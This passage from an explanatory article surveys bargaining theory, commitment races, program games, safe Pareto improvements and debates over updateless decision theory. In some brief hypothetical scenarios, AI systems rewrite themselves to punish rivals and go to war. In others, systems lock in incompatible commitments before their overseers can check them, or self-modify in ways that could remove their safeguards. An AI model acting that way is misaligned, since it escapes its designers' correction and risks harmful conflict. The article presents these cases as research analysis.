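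Kokotajlo makes a related point about the race as a whole. An agent that expects others to give in is tempted to commit to threats, but if most of them have defences of this kind, the threats mainly lead to damaging fights.

The method also depends on agents having similar ideas of fairness. If one agent believes that its fair share of the 10 dollars is 6, the other treats it as a bully, and about one time in six they both get nothing. Kokotajlo imagines a worse case, in which two AI systems rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. Because one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they go to war when they meet years later.

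The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard in bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have received. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 litres of fuel, and the second has room for only 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 litres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each agent demands its share under the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to 11.67 litres.

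Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

### Programs that read each other

Agents could also make their commitments depend on each other's. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites a 1984 program by the economist R. Preston McAfee for playing the prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate, and the pair is a program equilibrium because neither player can gain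 by submitting a different program.

A similar program for Chicken swerves if the other player's program is an exact copy and goes straight otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against this program gets at most 1. But Alice submitting "always go straight" and Bob submitting "always swerve" is also an equilibrium. With suitable programs, the players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee by itself, which in Chicken is 1.

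Reading code therefore lets Alice check a conditional promise, but it doesn't settle which promise she should make. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each prefers a different time and expects the other's program to give way to one that insists. Both submit programs that insist on their preferred time, so the meeting never happens. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

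### Safe Pareto improvements

Players may struggle to agree on a better outcome when they disagree about what would happen otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of replacing a game of Chicken between Alice and Bob with a payment of 5 dollars to each. Whether the replacement is better may depend on which equilibrium they would have played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 to address this problem. The players change the game so that, however they would have played the original, nobody ends up worse off and in some cases at least one of them ends up better off.

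For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it. If the first country would have had a 60 per cent chance of winning the war, it gets a 60 per cent chance of winning the lottery, and both avoid the destruction. The countries have to agree on these odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on a different version of Chicken, in which Bob has a third option, to concede:

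| | Bob goes straight | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice goes straight | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Alice swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Bob would never choose to concede, because swerving is better for him whatever Alice does. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, and the players can share it if they are able to make payments to each other. They agree that each will secretly write "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to acting on the result:

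| What they write | What they then do | New payoffs | Old payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "swerve" | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only Alice "straight" | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Only Bob "straight" | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both "straight" | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

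Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, and this rescaling doesn't change which choice is best. In both games, going straight is worthwhile only if the other player will swerve with a probability above 5/6. So if both players write down what they would have done on the road, the agreement can't leave either of them worse off. The agreement has to leave some danger of a crash, because otherwise the players would have more reason to write "straight".

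The method assumes that agents play two games the same way when the games have the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. An agent would violate it by playing Chicken more boldly on paper than on the road.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems imply that this kind of agreement can't improve the version of Chicken at the start of this section, even with payments between the drivers. When both swerve, they already get the largest possible total, 6, so their payoffs must stay at 3 each. Since 3 lies between 4 and −10, any rescaling that keeps the 3 fixed and raises the −10 also lowers the 4.

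The drivers can still gain by involving an outsider. They commit to swerving whatever they write, and then make payments that leave each of them with the payoff from the original game. If only Alice writes "straight", Bob pays 1 to her and 1 to the outsider, so that Alice ends up with 4 and Bob with 1. If both write "straight", each pays the outsider 13, which is as bad for them as a crash. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance, and the drivers share the price. If the outsider expects each driver to write "straight" one time in 12, as in the third equilibrium, this right is worth

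22/144 × 1 + 1/144 × 26 = 1/3

At that price, each driver's average payoff rises from 2.83 to 3.

The scheme requires someone who can enforce a fine as bad for a driver as a crash. The drivers must also not learn the price before they play, because knowing it could change what they expect of each other. And they must make no other commitments before the sale, so the scheme works only if the commitment race hasn't started.

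### When players would choose to renegotiate

Even when a safe Pareto improvement exists, each agent must want to take part, and there may be several improvements to choose from. DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that have beliefs about each other's programs and maximize expected utility. Each can add a renegotiation procedure to the program it would otherwise have used:

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, the program acts as it would have without the procedure.
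2. If both renegotiate, they work out what would happen without renegotiation.
3. Each produces a list of acceptable outcomes that are at least as good for both players. This list can depend on how the other program makes its own.
4. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that they can't improve for one player without hurting the other. If the lists don't overlap, the original result stands.

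The first result is that an agent never loses by adding some form of renegotiation, as long as it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. If renegotiation fails, the outcome stays the same, and if it succeeds, both players do at least as well as before.

But two agents that both renegotiate may still have lists that don't overlap. For this case, the second result guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In Chicken, the outcomes worth 3 and 3, 4 and 1, and 1 and 4 are all efficient, so each player is guaranteed at least 1.

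Suppose both drivers' original programs go straight. Alice adds to her list every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and her at least 1, and Bob does the reverse. The only outcome they both add gives each driver 1, which they can achieve with a lottery in which they both swerve 11 times out of 13 and otherwise crash. This is a poor result, but much better than the −10 each would get if they both went straight.

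Alice can add these outcomes without rewarding Bob for being stubborn, since he gets no more than he would by giving in to her completely. If she also listed the outcome worth 3 to each of them, Bob could remove the outcomes that give her 4 from his list and hold out for 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for this reason, their method can't always guarantee more than the minimum.

The argument for the guaranteed minimum assumes that Bob won't respond to Alice's longer list by shortening his own. *Update for readers*, a later note on a plainer account of the paper, calls the argument "pretty questionable" because Bob may have a reason to do so. Alice could perhaps fix this by adding the extra outcomes only if Bob doesn't shorten his list in response, but the note expresses little confidence that this works. The first result doesn't depend on the extra outcomes.

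The account also requires both players to know all the payoffs. An agent must either treat its choice of program as almost no evidence about what others will choose, or ignore such evidence, as a CDT agent would. An EDT agent facing a near copy of itself doesn't meet this second condition.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of these agreements on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size they considered. Allowing payments made improvements much more common, but it also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the gains could go to either side.

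Agents may also make commitments that rule out an improvement before anyone proposes it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* argues that safe Pareto improvements can make conflict less harmful without requiring a shared idea of fairness, but warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them may lock in incompatible commitments first. For instance, two AI systems might each program a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. In Chicken, if Bob has already installed a program that goes straight against everyone and never renegotiates, Alice's list of acceptable outcomes doesn't help her, and she must choose between swerving for 1 and going straight for −10.

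## Whether a general theory should be expected

An agent that commits to a policy before it has learned much can be stuck with a bad one, and so can the people who built it. Cole Wyeth turns this into a general argument against updateless agents in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, the 2025 post that calls Newcomb-like problems essentially absent from the real world. He thinks a theory of agency should help people build agents that succeed in this universe. Many researchers in the field instead want agents that do well on average across all mathematically possible universes, which he considers the wrong goal.

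### What designers should want

In Wyeth's example, Omega again tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega offers the agent 10 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 1,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have turned down the 10 dollars on tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of refusing the 10 dollars is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 dollars, while that of accepting them is 0.5 × 10 = 5 dollars. An agent that learns of the game in advance would therefore want to commit to refusing.

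Suppose the designers already know, when they build the agent, that the coin has landed tails. An updateless agent whose prior gives heads a probability of one half still turns down the 10 dollars, for the sake of a prize in a world that its designers know is not theirs. Wyeth calls such losses a tax, and an agent with a broad prior may incur them for the sake of a great many imaginary worlds. An ordinary learner usually corrects its early mistakes as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps choosing by its prior. Wyeth therefore counts such an agent as an alignment failure unless its prior is close to what its designers believe. He wants agents to keep updating at least until they know more than the people who build them.

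One reply is that an agent that foresees regret will commit itself in advance anyway. If it expects to meet Omega, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it refuses the 10 dollars. Demski and colleagues want designs that tile, meaning designs an agent would keep even if it could rewrite itself, because an agent that changes itself might also remove its safeguards. On this view, designers may as well build an updateless agent from the start.

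Wyeth accepts that powerful agents would rewrite themselves, but only for future decisions. An agent that already knows the coin landed tails takes the 10 dollars and binds itself only about later tosses. The danger is that a newly built agent may be able to rewrite itself when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth sketches two safeguards. Designers could withhold the ability until the agent is about as intelligent as they are. Such an agent doesn't tile, which Wyeth can accept because he thinks embedded agents can't fully trust their control over their later selves anyway. Or designers could build an agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself early on, perhaps because it trusts only them to change its code. An updateless agent with a very cautious prior is another version of this second safeguard, so Wyeth's argument is more an objection to fixing a policy in ignorance than to updatelessness itself.

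Wei Dai, who devised UDT, questions whether designers can know that the other worlds are unreal. In a 2025 exchange with Wyeth, he pointed out that a whole collection can be simpler to describe than its members. A program that prints every whole number in turn is shorter than one that prints a particular number with a million random digits. In the same way, "every possible universe exists" may be a simpler hypothesis than "only this one exists". Wyeth answered that one would still have to specify which universe one is in, which roughly cancels the saving. He still gave hypotheses of this kind a probability of about one third, but thought a superintelligence would probably find reasons to dismiss them. A probability of one third is high enough to matter, because if worlds where the coin landed heads exist too, refusing the 10 dollars helps to win a real prize there, and the designers must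 decide whether they care about worlds they can never reach.

Vladimir Nesov objects that updating is not the central difficulty. He treats the outcome as the result of three calculations:

outcome = C(A(O))

In a decision problem, O produces an observation, the agent A turns it into an act, and C turns the act into an outcome. Updating takes account of what O produced. But C may contain another copy of the agent, and the agent must still work out how that copy's behaviour is related to its own. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its twin faces this question however much it has learned. The absent-minded driver faces it in both O and C, because his choice at the first junction helps determine whether he reaches the second. Nesov adds that even an updateless agent has already updated on which decision problem it is in.

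Wyeth replied that he didn't think updatelessness was the only problem, and that he was concentrating on it because he had been investigating an updateful theory of embedded agency. If Nesov is right, a general theory would need much more than even a perfect rule for when to update.

### Agency and biological life

Wyeth also doubts that there is a single theory to find. In February 2026 he published *We are confused about agency*, titled after a common refrain among researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until mathematicians have done more work. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that the claim is wrong. Economics, statistics, learning theory and other fields already share many concepts for describing agents, and he suspects that the subject is complicated rather than confusing.

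He compares agency to biological life. Organisms all evolve, carry genetic information and obey thermodynamics, but the mechanisms they live by vary widely. He expects agents, too, to share some general features while working in many different ways. He thinks expected utility maximization works well for ideal agents, but sees no prior reason to expect an equally clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited memory and computing time. Different models might suit different aspects of their behaviour.

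Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who rejects expected utility maximization as a foundation, replied that the phrase means the current theory has anomalies, which suggest that a much better one can be found, and not that the field has no theory. Before Einstein, he argued, physicists could have defended their ideas of space and time by citing all the equations that used them successfully. Wyeth answered that Einstein began with a specific problem, the constant speed of light, and that little progress outside physics consists of replacing one elegant theory with another. Ngo then accepted that his argument relied on there being a clean theory of bounded agents to discover, and said he hadn't realized this was their main disagreement.

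Many problems could count as anomalies. An agent that learns how a coin landed or works out a digit of pi may abandon the plan it judged best beforehand. One that reasons about its own code may be led by a proof to take five dollars when it could have taken ten, and a prior gives no guidance about possibilities it leaves out. But the known remedies support Wyeth's view, because each requires a different condition. The absent-minded driver must be able to randomize, players who predict each other must share an oracle, and learners must be able to recover from mistakes. An agent that can rewrite itself needs an environment that doesn't penalize particular ways of thinking, and drivers in a commitment race need similar ideas of fairness.

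Another commenter, whose name is not known, argued that a theory of agents with computing power b should approach the theory of unbounded agents as b grows without limit, just as relativity approaches Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth replied that this describes what a clean theory would be like but doesn't show that one exists. The commenter said the argument was never meant as a proof, and that the two of them had started with different expectations.

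Knowing the limit also doesn't help much in understanding agents that fall short of it. The blogger nostalgebraist made this point in 2018, in the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, using series that add up to π. For example, ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, while ten terms of 3 + 4/(2 × 3 × 4) − 4/(4 × 5 × 6) + … give 3.1418. The limit is the same for both series, so it can't explain why one is so much closer to π after ten terms. Many theories of bounded agents could likewise share one unbounded limit but imply quite different decisions.

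nostalgebraist's larger claim is that ideal theories of rationality are of no use to embedded agents. Such a theory typically takes a set of practical strategies and recommends searching all of them for the best. The search itself is not practical. The algorithm for logical induction, for instance, runs more slowly than the traders it pools. Any agent that people can build is just one strategy in the set. Every useful technique that a computer can carry out already belongs to some strategy, and the theory adds only what no computer can do. On this view, a chess champion doesn't even approximately follow the rule "consult all possible players and weight their moves by past performance", though she may play much as it recommends.

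A commenter offered chess as a counterexample, where an ideal did suggest a practical method. Searching every line of play to the end would be perfect but would take far too long, so programs search a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the resulting positions, and they play well. nostalgebraist replied with the point about π, that calling a method a shortened version of the ideal doesn't explain why it works better than other shortened versions.

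Wyeth's longest exchange was with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who studied proof-based agents in 2014 and has since left alignment research. Benson-Tilsen granted that life might be the best available comparison, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. After Linnaeus classified species, a biologist might have thought the subject had its basic concepts, without imagining what Darwin would add. Even in 1900, biologists did not know about the networks through which genes switch each other on and off.

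Benson-Tilsen agrees that there will be no elegant and complete theory of bounded agents. But he argues that people can understand a computer's operating system through a few layers of well-chosen ideas, even though it contains many details for dealing with screens and keyboards. For minds, he would look for the elements that an individual mind converges on and keeps when it modifies itself.

Wyeth thinks one person could already build a unified picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar and wondered whether they disagreed after all. Both thought such a picture would fall short of what AI alignment requires. It might also fall short of a decision theory. By analogy, natural selection explains both thick and thin fur, but which is better for an animal depends on the climate.

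### Wei Dai's doubts

Dai had lost confidence in his own theory some years earlier. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is unsure whether UDT is on the right track. He thinks its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He lists seven open problems, including commitment races, the difficulty of game theory between updateless agents, and the meaning of "if my program returned a different output". The others concern selfishness, beliefs about one's location, mixed populations and human self-knowledge.

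Suppose a selfish man is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 10 dollars for himself and 100 dollars for the other. Before the copying, the man thinks he is equally likely to become either copy, so he wants the 100 dollars chosen. Afterward, the copy who chooses wants the 10 dollars. UDT avoids this conflict by assigning utility only to whole worlds, without singling out anyone in them as "me". But people do seem to care specially about themselves, and Dai asks what they should do about it.

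UDT also treats disputes about location as differences in preference. Suppose Sleeping Beauty can pay 40 cents at each waking for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. If she cares about her total winnings, always buying has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.10 dollars. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10 dollars. She therefore declines the ticket in the first case, as a thirder would, and buys it in the second, as a halfer would, without assigning a probability to where she is. Dai suspects that this sidesteps the problem, because it leaves open where such preferences should come from.

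Another problem arises when most of a population follows UDT, a few members follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Suppose they meet in random pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. If 90 per cent follow UDT and cooperate, their average payoffs are

UDT: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

CDT: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

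The CDT agents do better than the UDT agents, even though the UDT agents have no reason to change, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected.

UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code, so its relationship to other agents is a well-defined mathematical question. People don't have such code, and Dai doesn't know how they should judge whether someone else's decision is linked to theirs.

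Most of these problems affect other theories too. The selfish man's preferences change when he is copied, whichever decision theory he follows, and an EDT agent also needs to know how its choices are related to other people's. The list is therefore evidence against the idea that UDT completes decision theory, but it gives little reason to return to CDT. Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of the nature and methods of philosophy. In 2023, he knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems.

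### Measuring one theory against another

Dai's mixed population is a problem for ranking decision theories by how much their followers earn, because CDT's followers earn more than UDT's there but less in Newcomb's problem. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning" can't settle which theory is right, because people first have to decide what counts as winning.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone who compares the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is evaluating acts as EDT does, and someone who holds the contents of the boxes fixed is evaluating them as CDT does. Caspar Oesterheld had already argued that a measure precise enough to decide between the theories would itself be a decision theory.

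On the standard view, which Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, irrationality sometimes pays, as when nobody blackmails a man who is known to refuse hush money. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging decision theories by their success. He doesn't think EDT agents' winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate them, because their success doesn't generalize. He wants a theory whose followers do well both in worlds that contain Newcomb problems and in other worlds. This test is more demanding than a single favourable example, but someone must still choose the worlds and weight them. For example, Dai's population would favour CDT, while a population made up entirely of copies would favour UDT.

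A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* argues that winning is still a good guide in Newcomb's problem. The commenter says that the usual table includes outcomes that can't happen if the predictor is right, such as taking both boxes and finding the million, and that a good agent considers which outcomes are really possible. This is persuasive if the predictor is perfect. But if she is right 99 per cent of the time, all four outcomes are possible, and the old disagreement about how to compare them remains.

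Other standards of performance also leave much open:

- **Avoiding sure losses.** An agent can meet this standard by acting as though it had some prior and utility function, but the standard doesn't say which. Even an agent with ranges of probabilities can meet it by choosing its plans carefully.
- **Doing well in the long run.** This requires many chances to try again, which an agent behind the wrong door doesn't have.
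- **A good record so far.** A record is useful only if the same causes will be at work in future. Yudkowsky notes that past evidence fits the hypothesis that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, worked until 8 October 2007 and then stopped. The obvious reason to reject this hypothesis is that it is more complicated, which is Occam's razor again.
- **Giving the right answer in examples.** People may reject EDT because it pays a blackmailer, but in doing so they rely on a judgement about the case and have not measured performance.

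Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the choice of beliefs and decision rules must also rest on principles that people accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor. They don't think this makes the choice arbitrary, because people can reflect on these principles as they do on ethical ones. They favour suspending judgement where the principles don't settle a question.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* draws the stronger conclusion that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the debate to arguments about the best programming language, and contrasts it with disagreements about the chemical structure of benzene, which have a right answer. But programmers can often agree on the best language for a particular job. Similarly, people who agree on an environment and a measure of success can rank decision theories for that purpose.

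Designers are sometimes in this position. Before a reliable predictor examines their agent's program, they can agree that the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if they disagree about whether taking one box is rational.
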